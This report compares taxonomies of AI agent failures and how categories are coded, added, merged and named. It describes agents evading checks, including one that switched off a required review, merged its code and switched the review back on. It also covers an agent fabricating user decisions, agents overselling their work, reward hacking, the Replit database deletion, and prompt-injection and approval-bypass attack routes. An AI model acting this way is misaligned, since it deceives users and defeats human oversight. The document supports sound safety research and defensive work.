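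The mix of cases also matters. In 65% of the 695 incidents, a person took part at every step, as in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. The team found all 12 modes at both low and high autonomy, but they concede that this is partly because of how they built the list, and that a corpus weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different categories. They coded autonomy in only two bands because the reports rarely gave enough detail for more. This puts an agent whose user approves a plan in advance in the same band as one whose user sees only a summary afterwards.

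### Starting from an existing scheme

The Carnegie Mellon team adapted its three stages from the guidelines for human-AI interaction that Amershi and colleagues published in 2019. Those guidelines had four stages: initially, during interaction, when wrong and over time. The team merged the first two because a user may be unsure at any point in a task what the agent is or what it can do.

A borrowed frame saves work and makes the result easier to compare with earlier research, but it also affects which categories can form. The coders grouped descriptions within stages, so a breakdown that spans several stages could not become one mode. Wang and colleagues point out that insufficient control, intervention failure and lack of repair all concern the user's ability to limit an action, respectively before, during and after it. Coders who started without the stages might have made these a single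 category with three parts.

The MIT AI Risk Repository relies much more heavily on earlier schemes. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted them using best-fit framework synthesis. The researchers chose an existing taxonomy, labelled as many risks as they could with it, looked for themes among the risks that did not fit, changed the taxonomy to accommodate them and repeated the process.

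The AI Risk Repository bases its taxonomy of harms on a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas of risk from language models. The risks that most often failed to fit concerned the safety and limitations of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The new domain covers AI safety, failures and limitations, including systems that pursue their own goals and risks from interactions among several agents. A second taxonomy, based on a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, classifies risks by cause. It records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

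This method produces a coherent scheme faster than starting from nothing, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the first framework shapes how coders read everything afterwards. The more important difference from the Carnegie Mellon work is that the repository collects risks other authors thought worth listing, whether or not they have happened. It therefore leaves out any failure that no framework mentions, however often users encounter it. Multi-agent risks appeared in only 7% of the frameworks, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents fail together.

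The labels also had less checking, since one person coded each risk, with team discussion where needed. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would apply the categories consistently. The repository works best as a list of things to look for. A developer could compare a new incident taxonomy with the repository's 24 subdomains and ask, for each one missing from the taxonomy, whether such incidents didn't happen or just weren't reported.

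### Coding the full run

Annotators who have an execution trace, a step-by-step record of what an agent did, can find where a run went wrong without relying on a journalist's account. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) came from traces of seven open-source frameworks in which several language-model agents divide up a task. Six expert annotators analyzed 200 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 failure modes in three broad groups. Agreement among three annotators who labelled the same 15 traces reached a kappa of 0.88.

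MAST counts a run as a failure when the agents do not achieve the task's objective. That suits a developer who wants agents that work, but it excludes some runs that matter to anyone compiling a list of risks. If an agent finishes its task by skipping a required approval, its run counts as a success and would never reach the annotators.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used a similar method in *AGENTRX* to find the decisive mistake in each of 170 failed runs. The runs came from three settings: customer service for a simulated shop, troubleshooting of cloud services, and open-ended work with websites and files. Three annotators first marked every failure in a run, with a short description and a reason for each. They then identified the critical failure, meaning the earliest one from which the agent never recovered, and categorized the run by that failure alone.

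The distinction matters because a run often contains several failures. In the 44 runs on websites and files, the annotators marked 295 failures, and 68% of the runs had at least two. Coders who labelled the last visible error instead would often record a symptom. In one run, an agent acted as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not, and based all its later plans on that mistake. Much later, a safety filter blocked the run. The critical failure was the invented download, although the block is easier to see.

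The annotators merged their descriptions into nine categories and froze the definitions once new runs produced no new kinds of failure. They then tested the list on 45 runs from other collections, including MAST. They could place every run, but the list has no "other" category, so the test doesn't show that every run fitted well. On 30 runs from the original settings, the three pairs of annotators agreed with kappas of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90.

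When Barke and colleagues ran their automated diagnosis on 1,022 MAST traces, 7.6% received a label with no MAST counterpart. Four of the diagnosis's nine categories are missing from MAST, including invalid tool calls and requests that no available tool could fulfill. The categories differ partly because MAST's developers were looking for problems in how systems of agents are designed, coordinated and checked. Two careful teams working from overlapping evidence thus produced different categories, which suggests that a taxonomy depends on what its developers set out to find as well as on the failures themselves.

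Reading traces is also slow. Each run took an annotator 20 to 24 minutes on average, and all 170 runs took 62.5 hours. A developer whose product serves millions of users can read only a tiny fraction of its traces this way.

### From session logs to measured behaviours

In August 2026, researchers published an analysis of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, drawn from the public dataset SWE-chat and their own internal use. They wanted to know how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, which incident reports cannot show.

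A blog post by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt on coding agents' misbehaviour inspired a search for agents that gave a false impression of success. Reading individual sessions suggested two narrower behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it tells the user that its work is more complete or better tested than the log supports. It evades a monitor when it weakens or bypasses a check on its own work without the user's permission.

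Neither was wholly new, since the AgentDoG 1.5 tree already has leaves for unverified information and for bypassing approval, and Lemkin had complained about false test reports. The sessions added detail about what these failures look like. One agent needed to merge its changes into a project's main code, but the project required a reviewer's approval. The agent switched off that requirement, merged the changes and then switched the requirement back on. Another agent's tool for asking its user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time and saved the answers in a file as the user's decisions.

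The team then needed a way to find such cases without reading every session. They built a rubric, a detailed set of instructions by which a language model could judge a log, in the following steps:

1. They gave Claude Fable a plain description of the behaviour, examples of finished rubrics for other behaviours and annotated sessions. The model drafted a definition, a decision procedure and an output format, with worked examples, and the researchers rewrote the draft where necessary.
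2. They ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, read a selection of the cases it marked severe, compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand, and revised the wording.
3. After several rounds, they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case that each severe finding was wrong and then decide whether the finding should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

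For the measurement, Claude Opus 5 judged each session, recording whether the behaviour was present, whether that decision was close, and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to have serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live, or be flagrant, such as a fabricated approval.

Much of the rubric distinguishes between cases that look alike. An agent that repairs a faulty test has done its job, but one that deletes the part of the test it failed has evaded a check. A user who says "commit this" has not authorised the agent to skip the checks that normally run when it saves code, but a user who agrees after the agent has explained what it wants to skip has authorised it. In open coding, researchers settle such boundaries through discussion, but they have to be written down for a model judge, so the rubric is a stricter codebook than many human coders use.

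The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. These rates are better evidence of frequency than any count of incidents, but they depend heavily on who was in the sample. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user set unusually explicit rules for code review. Many other sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions that had one must be higher than 1.9%.

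The sceptical second model examined only cases already marked severe, so it could remove false alarms but could not find cases the judge had missed. The researchers found omissions by the agent especially hard to detect, such as calling its work ready without running a required review, because the judge has to search the whole log for something that is not there. Reading a random sample of the sessions the judge had cleared would better show how many cases it missed.

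### Where language models need checking

In the session study, language models drafted definitions and searched thousands of logs, while people chose the behaviours and settled the difficult boundaries. Each judgement also covered only one behaviour, and models do much worse when they have to choose the right category from a long list, as the AgentDoG 1.5 detectors had to.

Barke and colleagues tested this with their tool for diagnosing failed runs. It derives rules from the agent's tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far, then checks each step against them. For example, when a shop's agent said 11 T-shirt options were available, the tool generated a rule to recount them from the shop's data. A model judge, GPT-5 in the main tests, used the list of broken rules to choose the critical step and the category. The table compares the judge's categories with the human labels, first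 without the tool and then with the version that did best in each setting.

| Setting | Failed runs | Judge alone | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop | 39 | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Cloud troubleshooting | 42 | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| Websites and files | 44 | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| Runs from other collections | 45 | 46.7% | 59.3% |

Newer models may be more accurate, but the pattern of errors would still matter. In the simulated shop, human annotators attributed a third of the failures to users not giving enough information. The judge assigned none of these failures to that cause, with or without the list of broken rules. Without the list, it also used failure to follow instructions as a catch-all. A developer who relied on these labels to choose training categories would have left out the most common cause of failure in that setting and overestimated another.

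Extra evidence can also mislead the judge. In one cloud-troubleshooting run, a query failed because the service it addressed had a connection problem. But most of the rules the tool had generated were about whether the agent had written the query correctly, and they pointed the judge towards the wrong kind of failure.

A second model cannot adequately replace a human check. In *BenchTrace* (2026), which tests how well agents reflect on their failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same runs. Their agreement on the type of failure, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks, even though the comparison covered only failures that both models had found in roughly the same place. Agreement was noticeably lower on two tasks with more complicated taxonomies. Human experts settled the conflicts. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports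 similar disagreement among model judges given the same inputs and definitions.

Other researchers have automated the grouping step. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures of language models in general, converts each failed case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. The embedding includes the model's output and the verdict on it, so cases are grouped by how the model failed, not just by subject. An algorithm then finds dense clusters, and a language model writes a description of each.

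Automatic clustering can save many hours of sorting, but it can miss new categories. The algorithm treats cases outside the dense clusters as noise, and the first example of a new kind of failure is likely to be one of them. Open coding lets a single strange case start a new group, but with automatic clustering, somebody has to read the cases left out of the clusters to find it.

The quality of the clusters also depends on what the embeddings capture. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) reports that standard text embeddings miss the structure of agents' reasoning. It also reports that failures within one fixed system tend to recur and to be of a limited number of kinds, which makes them easier to cluster. A developer with many logs from one product therefore has a better chance of finding useful clusters than someone working with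 news reports about hundreds of products.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes AdaMAST, a method in which language models write the categories instead of people. The models derive each failure mode's name, definition and typical evidence from a system's own traces, with no human annotation of those traces. A taxonomy passes only if independent annotators apply it consistently to traces that were not used to build it. This guards against vague definitions, but annotators can still consistently apply categories that don't help anyone prevent failures.

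All these methods are limited by their input. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which used language models for part of its taxonomy, notes that its categories reflect the datasets, models and ways of organising agents in its corpus, and that deployed systems may show further failures in areas such as planning and memory. Methods that begin with failed runs also miss agents that do harm while completing the task. *Taxi* (2026), a system for clustering agents' steps at large scale, covers behaviour in general and can assign steps to clusters without calling a language model each time, which makes it practical to include successful runs. Before a cluster of similar actions can become a risk category, someone still has to read examples and decide whether the agent should have acted that way.

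## When is a category added, split or merged?

People who classify cases can agree that a group of them belongs together but disagree about whether it should have its own category. Changing a taxonomy takes a lot of work because developers have already labelled data, written tests and trained detectors with the old categories. Microsoft and Cisco both revised their agent taxonomies in 2026 and explained why. Microsoft added distinctions between closely related attacks, while Cisco removed one, probably because the two companies use their taxonomies differently.

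### Microsoft's seven additions

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published its first taxonomy for agents in April 2025. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe using failure mode and effects analysis, a method for working out in advance how a system could fail and what would follow. They interviewed outside developers and worked through the threats with teams across Microsoft. They identified 27 failure modes and sorted them by whether they concerned security or safety and whether they were unique to agents.

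The list was largely a forecast, but Microsoft explained at the time that the team had also catalogued failures from red-teaming the company's own agents. One imagined scenario was close to the Replit deletion three months later. In it, an agent that adds entries to a database finds that storage is nearly full and deletes all the existing entries to make room.

By June 2026 the team had spent another year attacking deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* lists seven new categories and gives three reasons for them besides the red-teaming. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw had spread quickly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to external tools, had become widespread and accumulated vulnerabilities. Computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would, had moved from research into products.

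| New category | Closest category in 2025 | What the addition separates | Evidence in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Tool compromise | A third-party component carries harmful instructions in plain language, with no malicious code | 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace |
| Goal hijacking | Agent compromise | An attacker redirects the agent's goal without fully taking over the agent | Nothing specific |
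| Inter-agent trust escalation | Agent impersonation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent assigning the work does not check | Nothing specific |
| Computer-use visual attack | No real precedent, according to Microsoft | Instructions hide in what the agent sees, such as text too small for people to read | Operational experience, without cases |
| Session context contamination | Memory poisoning | Data planted early in a session biases its later steps | Red-teamers found it highly effective and hard to detect |
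| MCP and plugin abuse | Tool compromise | The attack exploits the protocol, for example when one server overrides another's instructions | 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025 |
| Capability disclosure | None | The agent reveals its tools, prompts or approval rules | A key step in many of the highest-impact attacks |

The last addition shows how an old failure can become a new category. Bryan and colleagues had left out failures that agents inherit from language models unless being an agent added something to them. Microsoft argues that a chatbot that reveals its prompt mostly damages its owner's reputation, while an agent that does so also reveals to an attacker which tools it has and when it asks for approval.

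The evidence is uneven across categories. Only session contamination and capability disclosure appear by name among the red team's findings. Public vulnerability figures support two more, though they show only that flaws exist, not how often anyone exploits them. Microsoft describes frequencies only as "high" or "very high" and doesn't give the number of engagements, so a reader cannot tell how many cases support each category.

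Microsoft also reports that the year's findings confirmed some of its predictions and disproved others, but it does not name the ones that failed. The three failure modes it describes as most frequent are bypassing human approval, prompt injection through outside content, and memory poisoning. The 2025 list included all three as failures already known from other AI systems. The findings do not name any of the six security failures that the 2025 list treated as unique to agents. Those failures may be rare, or the red-teamers may have had easier attacks available. Microsoft announced no removals, so a category whose prediction failed may still be on the list.

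All seven additions describe something an attacker does or can use, as one would expect from a year of red-teaming. The revision is therefore weak evidence about agents that fail without an attacker.

Some of the new categories also overlap. A plugin from a public registry with harmful instructions in its tool description fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse. Microsoft presents its taxonomy as an aid to threat modelling, and the overlap means at most a duplicated test for a designer working down a checklist. But it repeatedly causes disagreement when people have to assign one label to each case.

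### Cisco's merger

Cisco's taxonomy has to support that second use, because the company labels conversations to build and test detectors. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) set out the first version in December 2025. It had 19 objectives, defined as attackers' goals, with 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques beneath them. Prompt injection came under Goal Hijacking, and Jailbreak was a separate objective.

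The first version's categories overlapped. It listed obfuscation, which means disguising an attack so that filters miss it, as a subtechnique of direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreak. A coder classifying an encoded message that made a model ignore its rules could not use the obfuscation to choose among the three.

In September 2026, Cisco merged both categories under Goal Hijacking. It conceded that these attacks can differ in where the input comes from and which defences work, so it kept those distinctions among the lower-level techniques. Coders may still disagree about the technique, but they should now agree on the objective more often.

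Cisco's announcement gives no agreement figures from before or after the categories were merged. Disagreement over the hardest attacks is plausible, but it doesn't show how many ordinary attacks were also disputed.

### Failures without an attacker

At the same time, Cisco added a branch called Agentic Autonomy Failures, which filled a clearer gap. Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* had described the taxonomy as organised by attacker objective and attack technique. The Replit deletion had no attacker, so someone classifying it had no objective to assign. The agent's false statement about the rollback was easier to classify, because the taxonomy's first version listed hallucination as a type of harmful content that can occur without an attack.

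The new branch has three techniques. Excessive Agency covers an agent that exceeds its authority, for example by skipping a required approval. Cisco places the Replit deletion in this category. Goal Drift covers an agent that changes course on its own, by adding unauthorised work, substituting another goal or gradually abandoning its constraints. Reward Hacking covers an agent that pursues the appearance of success, for example by gaming its performance metric.

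In both Goal Drift and Goal Hijacking, the agent ends up pursuing something it was not asked to do, so Cisco distinguishes them by where the new direction came from. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to speed up one slow query and the agent starts redesigning the whole database. If nothing the agent read suggested a redesign, this is Goal Drift. If a document or a tool's response contained an instruction to redesign the database, it is Goal Hijacking. Cisco makes this distinction because the two need different controls. Screening what an agent reads can block a planted instruction, but it will not help with an agent that changes course unprompted.

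The rule is clear when coders have the full session log. But Goal Drift requires no *identifiable* outside instruction, and a news report may not mention one that existed. Coders working from reports with little detail will therefore tend to classify too many cases as drift. A separate value for "source of direction unknown" would avoid this.

Incidents involving several agents are harder to classify. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents coordinated through a message board, and Cisco labels the incident Reward Hacking and Excessive Agency. Those labels make sense if the agents count as one system. But if one agent changes course after reading another's note, the new direction came from outside that agent, so a coder who applied the rule to each agent separately could call it hijacking. The codebook has to specify whether "outside" means outside the agent or outside the whole system.

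### Adding a type of harm

According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker took ten types of harm from a framework by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Epistemic harm generally means damage to people's ability to form true beliefs.

MIT gives no reason for the three additions. Incident data suggest a reason for adding psychological harm. Drawing partly on the database the tracker uses, Wang and colleagues found 54 incidents of unhealthy dependency on AI systems. The case for adding epistemic harm is harder to judge because such harm often builds up across many small events. MIT notes that its scale rates individual incidents and does not capture such diffuse harms.

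These additions disturb old data much less than Microsoft's or Cisco's would. The tracker rates every incident on all 13 types of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so a new type does not take cases from an old one. If the tracker had allowed only one harm per incident, counts for the original ten types would have fallen just because the new types took some of their cases. The old incidents still need ratings on the three new scales, but MIT makes this practical by using a language model. It reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

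### Reasons for changing a category

Microsoft and Cisco explain their changes case by case, without a general rule. The most useful reason for separating two groups of cases is that they need different defences. In a tree that generates training scenarios, the equivalent reason is that they require different behaviour from the agent. An agent that finds a suspicious instruction in a web page should ignore it and carry on, while one that finds its task impossible within its permissions should stop and report back. If a single leaf covered both, the scenario writer would not know which behaviour to target.

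Only some of Microsoft's additions pass this test. Session contamination and inter-agent trust escalation each have their own new mitigations, such as limiting how much outside content can influence a session and verifying agents' identities cryptographically. The measures for supply chain compromise, including scans of tool descriptions for hidden instructions, also cover much of MCP abuse, so these two could have been one category. Goal hijacking, visual attacks and capability disclosure have no dedicated set of mitigations.

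The same test supports splitting human-approval bypass into three leaves, a change Microsoft did not announce. Its red-teamers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control. They wore users down with repeated requests, manipulated systems that do not always ask for approval, and built up to a harmful result through steps that each looked too minor to review. The first method calls for monitoring how often the agent asks, the second for a fixed rule that triggers the request, and the third for analysis of the whole session. Because these mitigations differ, the case for separate leaves is stronger here than for some of the seven additions.

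Splitting a category by cause is useful mainly when the causes call for different defences, and only if coders can establish which cause applies. The public evidence does not settle why Replit's agent deleted the database, so coders could not choose between two categories that differed only by cause.

Repeated cases are good evidence that a category is worth having, provided they are independent. Kumar and colleagues analysed 336 records in which a generative system acted, and 75 of them came from one security research site. If that site's researcher spends a month testing one type of attack, the registry gains many similar records even if the failure has not become more common. When attackers exploit a flaw that researchers have already disclosed, the team adds a second record only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of harm. A taxonomy team could similarly count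 how many different products, research groups and victims are involved before treating ten reports as ten independent cases.

Disagreement among coders signals a problem but doesn't identify its cause. Merging two categories can never lower the coders' raw agreement, and merging all of them would make it perfect, so better agreement after a merger does not justify it. Suppose two coders disagree on 20 of 100 records, and 12 of those disagreements are between prompt injection and jailbreak. Merging those two categories reduces the disagreements to 8, even though neither coder has read the records more carefully.

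Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, treat disagreement as a sign that a definition is incomplete and recommend more detailed wording. Cisco, where they work, has acknowledged that the definitions of some techniques, including jailbreak, were too imprecise for readers to apply consistently. A better definition might therefore have kept jailbreak separate from prompt injection. The paper's experiments do not settle this, because they covered only harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime.

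Those experiments show that detailed wording is not always enough for human coders. Annotators labelled 392 conversations using Cisco's long written definitions. When judging whether the user intended harm, three annotators failed to agree unanimously on 2.3% of conversations for hate speech but 30.1% for non-violent crime, a category that runs from copyright infringement to making drugs. A category that broad may need splitting rather than merging. Berlin and Swanda also looked at where most of the annotators differed from most of a panel of language models, and found that annotators had often filed a conversation under one category and missed others that also applied. Asking about each category separately would fix this without changing the tree.

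A large "other" category is also ambiguous. In the Agent Incident Registry, 113 of 487 records (23%) have a trigger in the "other" family. The seven named families include direct and indirect prompt injection, malicious components, misuse and autonomous action without an adversary. An "other" family that large would normally suggest a missing category.

The result was different when Kumar and colleagues mapped the same records to a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. They judged 36 records to be outside the list's scope, and each of the other 451 received at least one of the ten codes. This does not show that OWASP's list is more complete. It allows several codes per record, and 350 records have more than one, so a record that fits no code well can usually still be given one. The number of records left without a category depends on the coding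 rules as well as on the failures.

The next step is to read the 113 records. If thirty describe the same mechanism, they may warrant a new family. If the records have little in common, they belong in "other". The team uses fixed rules to derive families from a more detailed description of each trigger, so the rules may also have missed some records that belong in an existing family.

### Is one severe case enough?

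Some taxonomies include categories that have no recorded cases. Microsoft's 2025 list already included excessive agency, illustrated by a hypothetical HR agent that fires an employee when a manager has only asked for advice. Chang and colleagues consider it a limitation that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, relies on documented attacks. Their policy is to update Cisco's framework when new threats emerge or theoretical ones become real.

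If a plausible mechanism can justify a category, so can one severe, well-documented case, because it proves that the failure is possible and that the existing safeguards did not stop it. Waiting for a second case, such as another deleted database, would leave the failure untested in the meantime.

A single case is a poor guide to where a category's boundaries should be. The Replit deletion could support a leaf for ignoring a standing instruction, running destructive commands after an unexpected result, or taking any irreversible action on live data, and each leaf would generate different scenarios. A second case, such as the Cursor agent that deleted a production database and its backups, helps coders see which details recur.

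A developer can write a test from the first case immediately and mark the leaf as provisional, with a review date. Details that may be accidental, such as the freeze or the empty query result, can vary between scenarios without becoming part of the leaf's definition. Chang and colleagues similarly leave the exact steps of each attack out of their taxonomy because there are too many and they change too fast.

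Even a provisional leaf adds combinations for the scenario generator to fill and another label for human coders to consider for every report. A team that adds a leaf after every alarming news report will soon have overlapping categories like those Cisco had to merge.

### What a split costs

Suppose a company splits "approval bypass" into the three routes that Microsoft's red-teamers used. Its coders reread all the old records, 80 from 2025 and 120 from 2026 (invented figures).

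| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old category: approval bypass** | **80** | **120** |
| User worn down by requests | 24 | 45 |
| System never asked for approval | 16 | 36 |
| Harm built up through minor steps | 8 | 27 |
| Report too thin to tell | 32 | 12 |

If the records are full logs, one coder would need about 67 to 80 hours to reread them, at the 20 to 24 minutes per log that Barke and colleagues measured. A second coder to check agreement would double the total hours. The company also has to retrain its annotators, which Berlin and Swanda consider too expensive to do at every revision.

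The trend is still unreliable. Classified cases of harm built up through minor steps rose from 8 in 2025 to 27 in 2026, but 32 of the 2025 reports lacked enough detail to classify. If all 32 belonged to this route, the 2025 total would be 40, and the route would have become less common, since the 2026 total is between 27 and 39. The apparent rise may simply reflect better logging.

Skipping the recoding of earlier records is worse, because the chart would show the old category falling to zero on the day of the split and three new ones appearing. Readers could mistake this for a change in how agents behave.

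If the company keeps approval bypass as a parent category, the category's total remains comparable with earlier totals, because the three routes and the unclassified reports still add up to it. This works only if the split does not draw in cases from other categories. The third route could do so because it resembles session contamination, and coders may start moving cases between the two. Coding a sample of new reports under both the old and new definitions would show how many cases have moved.

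Cisco's revision breaks comparisons differently, because it adds a category, Agentic Autonomy Failures, that has no earlier data. The category's count will start near zero in September 2026 unless someone looks for earlier cases, including any that coders had forced under an attacker's goal or left out.

Reused codes make the problem harder to notice. Like OB-002, the technique code AITech-2.1 has been reused, changing from Jailbreak to Excessive Agency. Even in the first version, OB-002 meant data theft in the main text of Chang and colleagues' report and jailbreak in the full list. Names are not much more reliable across companies. Cisco's Goal Hijacking now includes every jailbreak, while Microsoft uses the same name for a narrower pattern where harmful instructions look like part of the agent's legitimate task.

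Each label needs the category's name and code, and the taxonomy version the coder used. It also helps to keep the evidence in a form that does not depend on the categories. Kumar and colleagues store the original description of each trigger alongside the family derived from it, so a later team can regroup the triggers without searching for the sources again.

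## How are new categories named and defined?

People often go by a category's name even when they have its definition in front of them. Berlin and Swanda gave four annotators a long definition of non-violent crime that explicitly included piracy. Three of the four still did not flag a request for help downloading a copyrighted film for free, and the test set contained 100 similar cases. These three seem to have relied on their own idea of what counts as crime. Many developers, customers and journalists see only the name, so a misleading one can distort how they understand a failure.

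### What a name can describe

Some names describe a mechanism, such as Microsoft's "session context contamination", in which planted data biases an agent's later steps. The name suggests a defence, such as tracking where each piece of context came from, but doesn't describe the harm the agent did. Anyone using it to classify an incident also needs to know how the failure came about, which few public reports establish.

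A category named for its outcome takes less evidence to apply. Anyone who sees an agent list its tools and approval rules can apply Microsoft's "capability disclosure" label. But the label doesn't show how the disclosure happened. The agent may have followed an instruction planted in a document, or a user may simply have asked, and screening documents can help only with the first.

"MCP and plugin abuse", another Microsoft category, is named after the affected component, the protocol and add-ons that connect an agent to its tools. A company can tell from the name which engineers should respond, but the category groups attacks as different as a poisoned tool description and a server that overrides a trusted one. The same attacks would also need a new category if developers moved to another protocol.

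Other names imply intent. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list from the software security organisation OWASP, calls the last of its ten categories "Rogue Agents". It associates the category with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gives Replit as the example. "Rogue" suggests that the agent turned against its user. Using the name assumes that somebody has ruled out more ordinary explanations, such as the agent losing track of the freeze during a long session.

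### The OWASP Agentic Top 10

OWASP published the list in December 2025 to give security teams a shared vocabulary. The announcement describes each category in a phrase, which is too little for consistent labelling. Kumar and colleagues therefore wrote a minimum evidence rule for each category before applying the list to their registry. The table paraphrases those rules and adds the examples from OWASP's announcement.

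| Category | What the evidence must show | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's instructions or content redirect the agent's objective, decisions or actions | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within the privileges it has | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone or something abuses credentials, delegation or inherited privileges | None named |
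| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A plugin, server, package, model or other supplied part is hostile or compromised | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Code runs by a route that should not have allowed it | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored context affects later reasoning or tool use | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or intercepts a message between agents | None named |
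| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A fault spreads beyond the agent, session or workflow where it began | None named |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies too much on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful action | None named |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its function or authorised scope | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues present all ten as things early adopters have experienced, but they name an incident for only six. One of these incidents is EchoLeak, the emailed attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the registry lists as demonstrated rather than as realised harm.

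The list's names also describe different kinds of things. Memory poisoning is a mechanism, the supply chain is a component and unexpected code execution is closer to an outcome, so one event can fit several categories. Kumar and colleagues gave each record within the list's scope 2.14 codes on average. Names also differ between OWASP projects. A separate OWASP project for scoring agent risks has a category called "Agent Access Control Violation", which appears to cover much the same risks as "Identity and Privilege Abuse".

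### The Replit deletion under four schemes

| Scheme | Label | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, version 2 | Excessive Agency (AITech-2.1) | The agent's authority: it exceeded what it had and ignored a stop condition |
| Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon | Insufficient control | The user's position: Lemkin set a constraint and could not make it hold |
| Agent Incident Registry, from Kumar and colleagues | Semi-autonomous; realised harm | How much the agent did without approval, and whether anyone suffered a loss |
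| OWASP Agentic Top 10, from Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Rogue Agents (ASI10) | The agent's supposed disposition |

These labels are compatible but lead to different work. Cisco's label suggests a training scenario in which the agent should have stopped. The Carnegie Mellon label suggests a better control for the user, and the registry's labels help a researcher find comparable cases. "Rogue Agents" is the least useful label for a scenario writer because it doesn't identify which rule the agent broke.

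The OWASP label is also debatable. Replit's agent had working access to the live database, so it technically stayed within its privileges, which is part of the registry's rule for Tool Misuse (ASI02). But Lemkin had forbidden any changes, so in another sense the agent had no permission to make them. A coder cannot choose between ASI02 and ASI10 until the codebook specifies whether "privileges" means what the software allows or what the user allows. The registry accepts both codes, so it can leave the term undefined, but a training pipeline that assigns one failure mode to each run needs a definition.

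### One name with several meanings

Microsoft's Goal Hijacking category covers only cases in which harmful instructions are disguised as part of the agent's legitimate task. Cisco's Goal Hijacking covers every prompt injection and jailbreak, and any other case in which a user or a tool's response redirects the agent. OWASP's Agent Goal Hijack, as the registry applies it, requires an attacker, but the instructions don't have to be disguised.

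Three invented cases show where the definitions diverge. The entries are the most natural readings of each definition, not rulings by the organisations.

| Case | Microsoft | Cisco | OWASP, by the registry's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice contains a hidden "payment step" that makes the agent email out a customer list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A malicious user openly persuades a coding agent, through role play, to write malware | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
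| A harmless suggestion in a tool's response leads the agent to drop its task for another | No | Yes | No |

Individual organisations have not used the name consistently either. In May 2026, Berlin and Swanda described goal hijacking as "jailbreak techniques", although Cisco's published taxonomy still listed jailbreaks separately. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Risk Taxonomy*, which predates the final OWASP list, maps its "Goal Misalignment" category, which includes reward hacking, to both ASI01 and ASI10. Reward hacking needs no attacker, but the Agent Incident Registry, which Enkrypt AI now hosts, requires one for ASI01.

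Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* page suggests that a database could test a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents". The test would need a single stated definition of goal hijack, because adding up "goal hijacking" cases from all three organisations would combine attacks with hidden instructions, ordinary jailbreaks and some accidents.

### How "prompt injection" became standard

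In September 2022, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that users could type new instructions into an application built on GPT-3 and make it ignore its developer's instructions. Within days, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them as though the developer had written them. Security engineers could tell from the name that the application had mixed trusted instructions with untrusted text.

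In 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues extended the idea to "indirect" prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in content that the system retrieves. Standard lists then adopted the term, and Sotiropoulos includes it in a presentation of OWASP's 2025 top ten for language models. For agents, the term has become so general that OWASP maps it to six of the ten agentic categories, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

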